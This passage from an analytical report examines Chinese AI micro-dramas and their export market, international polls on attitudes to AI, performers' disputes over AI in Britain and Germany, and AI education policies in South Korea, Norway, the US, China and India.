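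These licences offer little to extras, like the digital likenesses Subramaniam imagined in India. Studios can also generate faces that don't resemble any real person. The recognisability standard doesn't cover these faces, and the Chambers guide mentions no Chinese equivalent of SAG-AFTRA's rules on synthetic performers.

American actors have the same problem with Chinese tools. Soon after Seedance 2.0 was released, someone used it to make a clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise. The Ankler's *When Pitt Fought Cruise* describes Hollywood's rapid, united response and then a "retreat" by ByteDance that the writer suspects was temporary.

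### Exports and competition with Hollywood

Chinese companies hold over 80 per cent of the overseas micro-drama market, by the regulator's count. DataEye expects that market to exceed $6 billion in 2026, about 50 per cent more than in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *AI Cuts Costs in USD6 Billion Overseas Short Drama Market* (2026).

It is very unclear how much of this comes from AI. In *Romance and suspense are carrying Chinese AI micro-dramas abroad. What comes next?*, Huang (2026) cites DataEye figures that put the overseas market for AI work at $100 million in 2025 and $650 million in 2026. Nine days later, Southern Metropolis Daily cited a figure of $4 billion from the same firm. AI work would make up about 11 per cent of the overseas market at the lower figure and two-thirds at the higher one.

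If the higher figure is right, overseas sales of non-AI serials would fall by about half in a year. They earned about $3.9 billion in 2025, if the whole market was worth about $4 billion and AI serials earned $100 million of that. They would earn $2 billion in 2026, when AI serials would take $4 billion of a $6 billion market. That could happen if AI serials replaced them very quickly, and the lower figure may be an old forecast that DataEye has since abandoned.

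AI has helped newcomers. VibeShort and StoryReel, two apps that specialise in AI dramas, launched in the first half of 2026 and were both among the 15 highest-earning overseas micro-drama apps for the first nine months. A single hit can also earn far more than it cost to make. Huang repeats a Chinese newspaper's report that *The Persian Revenge* cost 3,000 yuan ($443) to make and took more than $500,000 in three days, before promotion costs. An executive at the micro-drama service ReelShort told Yicai that viewers abroad accept AI less readily than Chinese viewers do, which could limit this growth.

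Even $6 billion is small beside Hollywood's business, since Netflix alone had revenue of about $45 billion in 2025. Two-minute micro-drama episodes are also no substitute for big action films. Romance accounts for more than 70 per cent of micro-drama viewing worldwide, and in Europe and the United States the familiar plots about domineering chief executives and marriages of convenience are especially popular with women aged 45 to 64.

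A phone serial can, however, take up time that viewers might have spent on a streaming service. Hongguo had 245 million monthly users in October 2025, and they spent more than two hours a day on it. It had overtaken Youku, one of China's older streaming services, that June. If Americans watched phone serials as much, Hollywood's streaming services would lose viewing time even if everyone thought the serials were worse than the services' own programmes.

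Cinema figures are poor evidence of such competition. PwC's *全球娱乐及媒体行业展望 2026-2030* (2026) reports that Chinese cinemas took 18.8 billion yuan in 2026 up to 14 July, compared with 29.2 billion in the first half of 2025. But one conventionally animated film, *Ne Zha 2*, earned more than 15 billion yuan in China in 2025, more than the 10.4 billion difference.

Quality also limits which productions most AI serials can compete with. He Tianping of Renmin University told Xinhua, in an article republished by the World Internet Conference (2026), that AI videos still show clear gaps in understanding human behaviour and that their characters may lack coherent logic. CRI Online calls sameness the genre's most pressing problem, as titles repeat the same plots about rebirth, time travel and the apocalypse. Ni Kaomeng, who started a Chinese alliance for AI-generated content, told Huang that the best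 overseas productions match American television and that some have been sold to Netflix, but he did not name any.

The more immediate loss for young Americans may be acting jobs. Ni said that Chinese companies used to make serials for foreign audiences by filming abroad or hiring foreign actors. AI-generated actors eliminate those jobs, and learning to use a video generator would not bring them back.

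Americans making AI serials can use the same tools. Innovative Dreams, the Los Angeles company behind *The Old Stories: Moses*, already includes Seedance 2.0 in its production system, according to themediabrain's *100 AI Studios Want To Re-Imagine "Old" Hollywood*. Chinese studios also need little time to train people. At one animation studio in Hangzhou, more than half of the roughly 100 animators had joined within the previous six months. Its head told CRI Online that newcomers used to need six months to a year of training to handle basic animation, but could now work on simple scenes after about a week. Such short training makes it doubtful that an early start gives a lasting technical advantage.

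## Whether people abroad accept AI in film more readily

Cheng reports that all four panelists said other countries had embraced AI more readily. Polls of public attitudes to AI largely support them, at least in India, South Korea and China, but there is much less evidence on whether viewers there accept AI in films. Performers in Britain and Germany have fought over AI much as American performers have.

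### What the public thinks of AI

For *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans that June. It asked both groups whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 19 per cent of Indians and 16 per cent of South Koreans, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Only Italy matched the American figure.

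No more than 30 per cent of adults in any country said they were mainly excited, though, so at least 54 per cent of South Koreans must have had mixed feelings or given no clear answer. The Indian figure also needs care, because people who have barely heard of a technology have little reason to worry about it. Only 14 per cent of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans. South Korea is better evidence for the panel's view, because it is rich and Pew Research Center found that awareness of AI rises with a country's income.

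Indians may be growing more worried about AI as they learn more about it. Every year, the polling company Ipsos asks people whether "products and services using artificial intelligence" make them excited and, in a separate question, nervous. Its 2025 survey covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that nervousness in India rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country, while excitement rose by 2. The average national sample was about 770 people, and chance would rarely produce a change of more than 5 points with samples of that size, so the rise is probably real. It came before JioHotstar released *Mahabharat*, so the series can't have caused it.

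Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that its survey, which by 2026 covered 32 countries, found almost as many people excited about AI as nervous about it. People in Asia and Latin America were more positive on average. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* shows that Americans were among the least positive. They were the most likely of any nationality surveyed to expect AI to make their country's economy worse, and most were pessimistic about its effects on jobs and online disinformation.

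But people in Britain and Australia are roughly as wary of AI as Americans are. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that AI products made 62 per cent of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50 per cent, and excited only 29 per cent. In Pew's survey, about half of adults in Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI.

Attitudes also differ within Asia. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, excitement about AI was highest in China and Indonesia. People in Japan, which has one of the world's largest animation industries, were among the least likely to agree with the survey's statements about AI, which covered both hopes and worries. The claim that people abroad accept AI more readily holds in India, South Korea and China but not in Britain or Italy. Neither Pew nor Ipsos polled Norway in 2025, so Schussler's remark that good schools had given Norwegians a more nuanced view is still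 untested.

Trust in government may explain part of the difference between countries. Pew Research Center found that people who are enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. In India, 89 per cent of people have that trust, compared with 44 per cent of Americans. Ipsos connects American pessimism with a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". AI classes like those Chuang proposed would do little to change that belief.

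### Fear for jobs and use of AI

Chuang blamed American students' fear of AI on misinformation, but people in India and South Korea are more afraid of losing their jobs to it than Americans are. *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (June 2026), from the financial-data company S&P Global, draws on surveys that asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I am afraid that Artificial Intelligence (AI) could someday eliminate my job." S&P surveyed 2,500 internet users in the US in March 2025 and 1,000 each in China, India and South Korea in June 2025.

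The company has also tracked how many people use generative AI. Its newest figures for Asia, in S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026), are from 2026, and its American figure is from 2025.

| Country | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center, 2025) | Afraid AI could eliminate their job (S&P Global, 2025) | Use generative AI (S&P Global for the US, S&P Global for Asia) |
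|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 45% | 46% (2025) |
| India | 19% | 68% | 86% (2026) |
| South Korea | 16% | 67% | 79% (2026) |
| China | Not surveyed | 47% | 89% (2026) |

Part of the gap in use comes from the figures' different dates, but India was already at 77 per cent in 2025, far ahead of the United States.

Over 70 per cent of Indians aged 18 to 44 thought AI might eliminate their jobs, compared with 55 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 24. Yet Indians use AI much more than Americans do, so this fear doesn't seem to keep people away from it. Fear may even push people to learn the tools, since workers who expect AI to change their jobs have good reason to practise. Chuang may still be right that some students avoid AI out of fear, but fear alone doesn't explain why a whole country would fall behind.

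People can find AI exciting in daily life and still expect to lose their jobs to it, so the low concern in Pew's survey is compatible with the high fear for jobs in S&P's. In another poll in the AI Index, more than 60 per cent of respondents in India and South Korea expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67 per cent of Americans expected it to eliminate jobs, Stanford HAI reports. Many Indians and South Koreans seem to fear for their own jobs but expect others to appear. Americans expect AI to damage the job market, but American workers are less likely than workers elsewhere to think it will replace them personally, according to Ipsos.

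General AI use is also a poor measure of creative use. Among people who use AI, 52 per cent in India make images or videos with it, compared with 31 per cent in China and 21 per cent in South Korea. Multiplying these figures by the share of online adults who use AI gives about 45 per cent of online adults in India, 28 per cent in China and 17 per cent in South Korea. South Koreans were the least worried people in Pew's survey, but few of them make images or videos with AI, the use closest to filmmaking. Most of the images and videos people make in these countries are probably for fun or for work outside film.

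S&P's figures leave out people who are not online, which matters most in India. If 60 per cent of Indian adults were online, for example, 86 per cent of that group would be only 52 per cent of all adults. Another online survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, has the same problem. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, and more than 80 per cent of employees in India and China said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Stanford HAI warns that in emerging economies such samples can contain too many young, urban and educated people. The differences between countries remained after the researchers allowed for age and education. But data on whole populations show more use of AI in richer countries.

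This bias matters less for the panel's purposes than it would for a study of the whole public, because the people who might compete with young American filmmakers are mostly young and online, and many live in cities. A survey that misses farmers in Bihar could still describe film students in Mumbai fairly well.

### What viewers think of AI in films and series

None of these surveys asked about films. Respondents asked about "products and services" that use AI may have been thinking of a chatbot or a map, and people's views can vary widely by use. In a 2024 Pew survey of 5,410 American adults, cited by Stanford HAI, 44 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, but only 20 per cent expected the same for arts and entertainment. Among the 1,013 AI experts Pew also surveyed, 48 per cent expected a positive effect on arts and entertainment. People who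 work with AI, as most of the panelists do, may therefore misjudge how the public will receive it.

The best recent evidence on American viewers is Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026). Luminate, an entertainment-data company, asked people whether various uses of AI would make them more or less interested in a film, series, song or game. AI put off more people than it attracted, but about a third were indifferent to it in most media, and 40 per cent in video games.

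Young Americans' interest in media made with AI differed sharply by age. Luminate measures "net interest", the share of people who would be more interested minus the share who would be less interested. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, it was positive for every kind of media. For films and series with AI-written scripts, their net interest was 58 points higher than that of 18- to 24-year-olds.

That difference is startling between people so close in age, but Luminate's summary gives no sample sizes, so the size of the gap could partly reflect a small group of teenagers. The 18- to 24-year-olds are today's film students and newcomers to the industry, and their dislike fits Chuang's account of American youth, but the teenagers' answers don't. If the Californians who signed his petition were in high school, they may have been unusual for their age, although a teenager can enjoy AI videos and still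 want AI kept out of her classroom.

Americans also object more to some uses of AI than to others. In a survey by the National Research Group, a market-research company, 56 per cent said that AI actors would never be as good as human ones, and only 7 per cent thought they already were, TheWrap reports. Almost three in five found it unacceptable for a studio to release a film that AI had scripted from scratch. But for every kind of content the survey asked about, the largest group said that AI would make no difference to their interest. Bugaj described Indian viewers as largely indifferent to how a show is made, and many Americans apparently are too.

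No survey has turned up that asks viewers in Asia or Europe comparable questions about films or series, so it is unclear whether Indians or South Koreans are more willing than Americans to watch a generated film. Viewing figures are a partial substitute. Chinese viewers clearly watch AI serials in very large numbers, whereas *Mahabharat* had a strong first day followed by much weaker viewing and terrible ratings. But viewing also depends on supply. Chinese apps offer a huge number of free AI serials, and no American service of similar size has given Americans the chance to accept or reject them.

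A fair comparison would need an experiment. Researchers could show the same clip to viewers in several countries and tell a random half in each country that AI had made it. The difference in how the two halves respond would measure dislike of AI itself, because both would have seen the same clip. If Bugaj is right, there would be almost no difference in India and a larger one in the United States.

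### The AI K-pop star

Rao's evidence on audiences came from pop music. She said that a company in South Korea was building an AI K-pop star with its fans, and that audiences there were invested in the process rather than put off by it. The star could chat personally with each fan.

Cheng doesn't name the company, but it could be JYP Entertainment, a large K-pop agency that said in September 2025 it would create AI artists with its technology subsidiary, Blue Garage. According to The Asia Business Daily's *JYP to Produce AI Artists*, the project is meant to find out whether AI can become "an entity that calls fans by name and truly connects with them". Personal chats would suit that aim, but other agencies are also working with AI, and neither Rao nor JYP has publicly confirmed the connection.

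If Rao meant JYP, she was describing a project at an early stage. When Asia News Network's *AI is no longer optional in K-pop* surveyed the agencies' plans, JYP had begun recruiting on a large scale but had no tangible results. No independent report of how fans responded has turned up. The fans Rao described would also be a poor sample of the Korean public, because people who dislike the idea of an AI star are unlikely to volunteer to help build one. Rao herself said the company was not aiming for broad reach.

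South Koreans have accepted performers who appear only as animated characters. Plave is one of the most successful "virtual idol" groups in K-pop. But human performers sing and move behind its characters. Its popularity is therefore evidence that fans accept animation, though little evidence that they would accept a star with no person behind it. YG Entertainment, another large agency, distributes Plave's music through a subsidiary. It has been more conservative about AI than its rivals, choosing partners with proven characters over developing AI itself.

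### Performers in Britain and Germany

The panel's warning was about creatives, so the attitudes of people who work in film matter more to it than the public's. British performers have been at least as firm as American ones. In December 2025 their union, Equity, asked members who worked in film and television whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to win protections against AI. Of those who voted, 99 per cent said yes. Screen Daily put turnout at 75 per cent of the 7,746 eligible members, which means about 74 per cent of all eligible members backed a refusal. By comparison, fewer than 18 per cent of eligible American actors voted for their 2026 contract.

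The two votes were on different questions, and a threat to stop work over AI is likely to draw more people than the approval of a finished deal. The British ballot was also only indicative, meaning it measured members' opinion but did not authorise industrial action. Even so, it would be hard to argue from these numbers that British performers accept AI more readily than American ones.

Equity went on to use the American contract as a model for its own demands, though the panelists might see the contract's rules as a handicap for Hollywood. Its general secretary, Paul W. Fleming, said the outcome in the United States had created "a clear global minimum standard for AI protections", according to *AI and the creative industries*, a commentary by the law firm Wiggin.

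In November 2026 Equity reached a deal with Pact, the British producers' trade body. Under the deal, producers get permission to use an actor's digital replica for a specific project instead of "blanket consent" (Cedar News, *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’*, 2026). Equity describes the terms as the first collective AI protections in British film and television (C21Media, *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers*). American actors won theirs in 2023, so British producers faced weaker collective limits for about three years. This supports the panel's view that studios abroad have had more freedom to use AI, but the ballot suggests that British performers wanted less of it.

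Almost 8,000 members could vote on the offer until 30 November, but no report of the result has turned up. The vote would be an imperfect measure of their views on AI, because the offer also covers pay and auditions. Creamer (2026), in *Equity secures AI protections for performers*, reports that it raises pay rates by 24 per cent for the biggest films and 9 per cent for television, and gives actors at least 72 hours' notice before they must submit a recorded audition.

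In Germany, some local voice actors are resisting an American company's attempt to obtain AI training rights. The actors, who dub foreign films and series into German, began to boycott Netflix early in 2026 over a contract clause that allows it to train AI on their recordings, according to Murray's Reuters report, *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026). Murray writes that Netflix sent the actors a letter attributing their concerns to a misunderstanding.

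The voice actors' association, VDS, represents about 600 performers, who fear that Netflix will use their voices to build AI that replaces them. VDS does not reject AI outright. Slator's *German Voice Actors Challenge Netflix Over AI Dubbing* quotes a statement in which the association credits Netflix with being the first streaming service to address AI in its contracts "rather than sweeping it under the rug".

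In September VDS asked Germany's cartel office to examine whether Netflix was abusing its market position, and backed several voice actors' complaint to Berlin's data-protection regulator, mobiFlip's *Netflix unter Druck* (2026) reports. By November, Matti Klemm, a well-known voice actor, was preparing to sue Netflix, according to dpa-AFX's *Synchronsprecher will gegen Netflix wegen Stimme in KI-Training klagen* (2026).

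German performers don't all agree on tactics. The actors' union BFFS negotiated with Netflix over AI in 2025, and in November 2026 the two agreed on higher payments to voice actors in successful productions. The yearly fund would grow from €475,000 to €750,000, according to the trade service DWDL, cited in *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt* (Schock, 2026). The most successful series would receive about €71,000, which is less than €1,800 each if split equally among 40 voice actors. The clause on AI training stayed in place.

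Some actors have lost work for refusing the clause. Netflix replaced the regular German voices in *Lupin* and *The Diplomat* because of the dispute, according to *Netflix schafft sich ab* (Peters, 2026). The new actors presumably accepted the terms. Such pressure can make a workforce look more willing to adopt AI than it is. It is probably stronger where performers have weaker unions, as in India and China, where some have also objected to AI. The European disputes don't show what performers in Japan or South Korea think.

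American actors' new right to refuse AI dubbing won't protect German dubbing actors either. If an American actor lets a studio dub her into German with a copy of her voice, the German actor who used to dub her loses the part and has no say under the American contract.

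## Whether schools abroad prepare young creatives better

Two panelists named countries where, they said, education had given people a better start with AI. Rao cited South Korea's planned AI textbook, and Schussler cited Norway's strong schools. Chuang's warning depends on a difference like this, because schooling can't be what leaves young Americans behind if schools abroad teach no more about AI than American schools do.

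### South Korea's AI textbooks

In South Korea, "AI textbook" can mean an AI digital textbook, which is software that teaches an ordinary subject, such as mathematics, and adapts its lessons to the pupil. A child could use one every day without learning how AI works or how to make anything with it. The term can also mean a textbook that explains AI itself, which is what Chuang thought American students were missing. Cheng doesn't say which Rao meant.

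If she meant the digital textbooks, her example was out of date. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government introduced them in March 2025 for English, mathematics and computer science. The technology news site Rest of World reports that the government spent more than 1.2 trillion won ($850 million) on the programme, including equipment and teacher training, and that publishers invested about 800 billion won more. Pupils, parents and teachers soon complained of factual errors, privacy risks, more screen time and extra work. A high-school student on Jeju Island said technical problems had delayed all his classes and the lessons didn't suit his level.

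Kang Kyung-sook, a lawmaker who opposed the programme, blamed haste. She told parliament that a printed textbook takes 33 months (18 to develop, nine to review and six to prepare for schools), but the AI textbooks went through the same stages in 18 months. Even a primary-school teacher who liked the software because it saved him time and helped struggling pupils thought the government should have tested it first and introduced it gradually.

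On 4 August 2025 the National Assembly passed a law that took away the software's textbook status by limiting the term to printed books and e-books (Choi, 2025, *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*). Schools could still use the software as supplementary material, but they lost the funding that came with textbook status. Adoption fell from 37 per cent in the first semester to 19 per cent in the second. The fall overstates schools' dislike of the software, since some that were happy with it may no longer have been able to pay for it. Politics also played a part in the change of status. Yoon had been removed from office that April, his successor had campaigned against the programme, and the ruling party passed the law without the opposition's support.

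Art students would have gained little even if the programme had survived. The government planned to extend the software to most subjects by 2028, but not to art or music, according to The Sun Malaysia's *30% of South Korean elementary schools using AI textbooks*.

Rao's remark fits a newer project better. In 2026 South Korea's Ministry of Education supported textbooks about AI for the first time, and by August it had picked 16 courses: six for primary schools, two for middle schools and eight for high schools. Working teachers are writing the books. Schools will try them in the first half of 2027, and those that choose them will use them from March 2028. The courses include AI ethics, linear algebra for AI, programming, and chemistry research with AI. The course closest to Chuang's concern is for high schools and explores media and society through "vibe coding", in which a person describes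 a program in ordinary words and AI writes it. None of the 16 titles mentions drawing, animation or film.

The textbooks are part of a much larger effort. *South Korea to foster AI talent across all stages of life* (Choi, 2025) describes a 1.4 trillion won plan, announced that November, to teach AI from primary school to postgraduate research. A week before the panel, the government said it had designated 3,307 schools, 27.7 per cent of the country's total, to focus their teaching on AI or try out ways of teaching it (*AI Integrates into Classrooms*, The Asia Business Daily). The ministry wants 4,000 such schools by 2027. Its August plan, *‘모두의 미래를 위한 교육’으로 ‘대체불가 인재강국’ 도약* (2026), makes the ability to understand and use AI one of four basic competences, alongside literacy, democratic citizenship, and social and emotional skills.

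Rao was right that South Korea takes AI lessons seriously, whichever textbook she meant. But the government mainly wants to train engineers and scientists. It is paying for AI research classes at science high schools and a fast track to a doctorate in five and a half years, and the education minister called AI talent "a matter of national survival". The general lessons may also help teenagers who want to direct, although they weren't designed for that purpose.

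South Korea has also started doing almost exactly what Chuang asked of American universities. A new state programme pays for courses in AI basics for students of every subject, and for training their professors. The Korean Council for University Education's *2026년 대학 AI 기본교육과정 개발 지원사업* explains that many students already use AI for their coursework without having learned how it works or how to judge its answers. The programme is therefore meant to address careless use, whereas Chuang wanted to address fear. Twenty universities joined at its launch in July, according to the ministry's announcement, *2026년 대학 인공지능(AI) 기본교육 사업 출범식 개최* (2026). They include Dongguk University, which has a well-known film department, but it is much too early for results.

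### Norway's near-ban

On 19 June 2026, three weeks after Schussler praised Norway's schools, the government announced that children in the first seven grades, aged 6 to 13, should generally not use generative AI at school. *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (Solsvik, 2026) reports that pupils aged 14 to 16 may use it cautiously under a teacher's supervision, and that pupils aged 17 to 19 should learn to use it properly for further study and work. The rules took effect with the new school year in August.

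The prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, argued that children who use AI too early may skip steps they need in learning to read, write and do mathematics. The government was already worried about those skills. One in four Norwegian pupils reads below the minimum level that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, considers necessary for further education and work, according to Universal-Sci's *Norway to restrict primary school pupils' use of AI*. The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools* reports that Støre dated the decline from about 2015 and partly blamed smartphones, screens and algorithms. Generative AI can't have started a decline that began seven years before ChatGPT. Støre's argument that it could make things worse is plausible, but the test scores can't establish it.

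"Ban" also slightly overstates the policy. The government told its education directorate to issue national recommendations, and schools can make exceptions, such as for pupils who need AI tools because of a learning difficulty. Digital Watch's *Norway restricts generative AI use in primary schools* adds that the policy will be reviewed over time. Teachers of 14- to 16-year-olds must learn about AI before they give their pupils access to it, which is consistent with Chuang's wish to educate the educators first.

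The policy mostly doesn't contradict Schussler. He credited Norwegian education with making people thoughtful about AI, and he can only have meant adults and older students, since nobody went through primary school with generative AI. A policy under which eight-year-olds don't use it, 15-year-olds may try it and 18-year-olds are expected to master it is a fairly good example of nuance. In June 2024 the Norwegian Directorate for Education and Training was already advising that pupils needed to learn to use such tools and that schools should shield the youngest from them, so the policy wasn't a sudden change of mind. The falling test scores are a bigger problem for his argument, because they cast doubt on how strong the schools now are.

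Norway's policy counts more against the wider argument about an early start. Norwegian children will usually have to wait until 14 to use generative AI in class. If early practice at school made creatives competitive, Norway would be deliberately putting its future creatives at a disadvantage.

### New York and Los Angeles

Chuang's argument has better evidence behind it now than it did at the panel. On 2 September 2026 New York City, the largest school system in the United States, announced a one-year halt to pupils' use of generative AI up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. The rule covers nearly 600,000 children, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Exemptions include pupils with disabilities who need assistive technology and those in career programmes such as computer science. A film production course might qualify,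 though the announcement doesn't mention one.

High-school students in New York get a little more access to AI. Up to 50,000 of them can join closely supervised trials of five AI products, some for only 15 or 20 minutes a week. The products help with close reading, mathematics and class projects, and none is for making pictures or films. All high-school students will also take two 45-minute AI literacy lessons a year, covering bias, ethics, AI's effect on careers, what AI can and can't do, and how to use it with judgement. Teachers can still use AI to plan their work.

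The Los Angeles school district went further, confirming the same day that it had restricted all students' access to generative AI for the 2026–27 school year, according to K-12 Dive, a trade publication on schools. Previously, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after taking a course in responsible behaviour online. A committee is due to recommend new rules by the end of the school year. For now, 17-year-olds at public schools in Los Angeles have less access to AI in class than those in Oslo.

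Chuang blamed teachers who had never learned the technology. The pressure for these limits came largely from parents. Education Week (2026) reports that activists in Los Angeles arrived at a board meeting to demand a moratorium and found that the district already had one. In April, New York had dropped plans for a high school devoted to AI after a wave of opposition, according to The Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash*. Chicago may follow, since candidates for its school board have been signing a pledge for a three-year halt to generative AI in schools.

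The parents' case doesn't depend on misinformation. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he had yet to see a study showing that AI helped children in elementary or middle school, apart from research funded by companies that stood to profit (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026)). The lack of evidence could be a reason to run trials, and New York is running some, though only for older students. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* calls the research mixed: some studies find that AI tutors improve learning, while others link AI-assisted essays to weaker critical thinking.

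Axios also cites a poll that supports Chuang's complaint about educators. More than half of teachers said their school had given them no guidance on how to handle AI. The problem is therefore due to school management at least as much as to teachers' lack of curiosity.

The bans probably cannot keep AI out of classrooms. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, points out that Google now puts AI summaries above its search results and that design programs such as Canva have built-in generators. Los Angeles has told students not to interact with the summaries. Victor Lee, who studies AI in education at Stanford, told Klein that it was hard to separate generative AI from other software. At AI on the Lot, Lori McCreary made much the same point about screenwriters. The bans also leave students free to use AI at home, where teenagers who want to make films would probably do most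 of their experimenting.

In the United States, by contrast, President Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 to promote AI education from kindergarten onwards, with a White House task force and a national student competition. But school districts decide most of what happens in their classrooms. In August 2026 the federal Department of Education wrote to schools about limits on classroom technology. It warned them not to confuse educational software with consumer products, but accepted that the decision was local. The country has no single policy to compare with South Korea's, and a student's chance of learning about AI depends heavily on where she lives.

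### China, India and the age at which children start

China requires more teaching about AI than New York does, but it also restricts how young children use the technology. Since autumn 2025, Beijing has required primary and secondary schools to teach at least eight AI lessons a year, four times as many as New York high-school students now get. National guidance issued the same year bars primary pupils from using open-ended generators on their own.

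India's education ministry announced in October 2025 that children would study AI and computational thinking from class 3, at about age eight, starting in the 2026–27 school year. The plan is ambitious because few of the country's roughly ten million schoolteachers have taught the subject.

| Place | Younger children | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI digital textbooks where a school chooses them; textbooks about AI from 2028 | The same, with extra AI teaching in designated schools |
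| Norway | Generally no generative AI up to age 13 | Cautious, supervised use from 14; proper instruction from 17 |
| New York City | No generative AI up to eighth grade in 2026–27, with exceptions | Two lessons about AI a year; small trials in high schools |
| Los Angeles | No access to generative AI in 2026–27 | No access in 2026–27 |
| China | No independent use of open-ended generators in primary school; eight lessons a year in Beijing | Eight lessons a year in Beijing |
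| India | Lessons about AI planned from age eight | Optional AI courses in many schools |

The Asian governments teach more about AI than the two largest American school systems, so the panelists were partly right. They were wrong to group Norway with those countries, because its rules for young children are close to New York's. Japan has many animation studios, yet The Decoder reports that it has urged special caution with children under 13 since 2023. The United Arab Emirates made AI a required subject from kindergarten to twelfth grade in 2025, but few people would consider its film industry a rival to Hollywood's. A country's AI teaching and the strength of its film industry aren't obviously related.

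### California's universities

Chuang's picture of American education running away from AI leaves out California State University (Cal State), the country's largest public four-year university system, which is in his own state. Cal State has about 470,000 students on 22 campuses and pays OpenAI to give all of them ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities. In May 2026, the month of the panel, it renewed the contract for three years at $13 million a year, according to Local News Matters' *CSU renews OpenAI ChatGPT contract* (2026). That comes to about $24 a year for each student and employee. When the first deal was announced, Cal State's chancellor said that no other university system in the world was doing anything on this scale.

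By March more than 3,000 people, including over 1,600 Cal State staff, students and alumni, had backed a petition against renewing the university's ChatGPT contract, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI*. The university was closing departments and proposing layoffs, so people could oppose the spending whatever they thought of AI. Others said that ChatGPT was not an educational product and helped students avoid the work that teaches them. Supporters answered that without the contract, students who could afford a paid chatbot would have an advantage over those who couldn't, and that the university's version protected students' data better.

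The best evidence on the students themselves is a survey that Cal State ran in autumn 2025, which more than 94,000 students and employees answered. NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) reports that 84 per cent of the students used ChatGPT and that 64 per cent said AI had helped their learning. Yet about 65 per cent doubted that it was benefiting education overall, 82 per cent worried about their job security and 83 per cent worried about its effect on creativity. The survey was voluntary, and fewer than one in five of those invited replied. Even so, most of the students who did reply use AI despite their misgivings.

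Some students do refuse to use AI. Jennifer Trainor, who teaches English at San Francisco State, told NPR of a "groundswelling of resistance" among students who object to AI's environmental cost, its bias, and the loss of their jobs and creativity. A computer-science student at San José State stopped using it for programming because she was leaning on it "as a crutch". Chuang might call the students Trainor describes misinformed, but the computer-science student's objection comes from her own experience with AI.

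Cal State also shows how Chuang's remedy can fall short. It already offers professors workshops on AI, but several told Mills Rodrigo that these mostly covered general uses, with little on how to teach with it. Professors set their own rules, so a student may have to use AI in one course and be punished for using it in another. The students' association said this created "confusion, fear, and mistrust". Some of the fear Chuang noticed in students may therefore be fear of getting caught using AI.

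Buying the software hasn't made everyone use it either. About 47 per cent of staff and students had activated their accounts by September 2026, according to The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (2026), and in the 2025 survey most students who used ChatGPT were on the free version. NPR's figures don't separate film or animation students from the rest. A breakdown would be useful because San José State's animation programme has sent many graduates to the Hollywood studios.

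### Film and art schools

Most future directors and animators learn their trade at specialist schools, so these schools matter more to the panel's warning than primary schools do. Not all the American ones are hostile to AI. Ringling College of Art and Design in Florida, known for computer animation, offers undergraduates an AI certificate. At Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles, a teacher in the film school sits on the university's generative-AI task force (Sundance Collab's *Story Forum*). These examples don't show how many students learn to make anything with a video generator, or how well they learn it.

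The opposition is strongest in the arts. In March 2026 Paul Eza started a petition, *No GenAI in Arts Education*, which argues that generative AI teaches students to take shortcuts instead of learning to write, draw, animate or film. It drew very few signatures, but it followed an open letter in which 40 artists, writers, editors, publishers and educators condemned the University of Alaska Fairbanks for promoting AI in its College of Liberal Arts. In January police had already arrested a film student there who protested by tearing AI-made pictures off the wall of a campus exhibition and eating some of them.

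These protests fit Chuang's description of the mood among young American artists, but they aren't evidence that he was right about its cause. Eza's complaint is about what students fail to learn when a machine does the drawing, and teaching them the limits and guardrails of a video generator wouldn't address that.

Nobody seems to have compared what leading film schools in different countries teach about AI. The panel offered no such comparison, and Rao's and Schussler's examples both concern general education. Most of what is known about training abroad comes from companies and short workshops, such as Schussler's in Norway and the brief training for newcomers at the animation studio in Hangzhou. Film schools in Mumbai or Beijing may be far ahead of those in Los Angeles, but that is a guess.

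### Whether AI improves or weakens creative skill

Even if schools abroad introduced young artists to AI generators earlier, whether that helped them would depend on how AI affects a person's own ability. At least some experiments have tested this.

Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked nearly 300 people to write a very short story. Some had to work alone, and others could get ideas from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model. Readers who didn't know which stories had used AI ideas judged those stories to be more novel and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the AI-assisted stories also resembled each other more. This matters for the small, devoted audiences that Bugaj had in mind, who presumably want something others aren't already making. People often complain that China's AI comic dramas are too similar, too.

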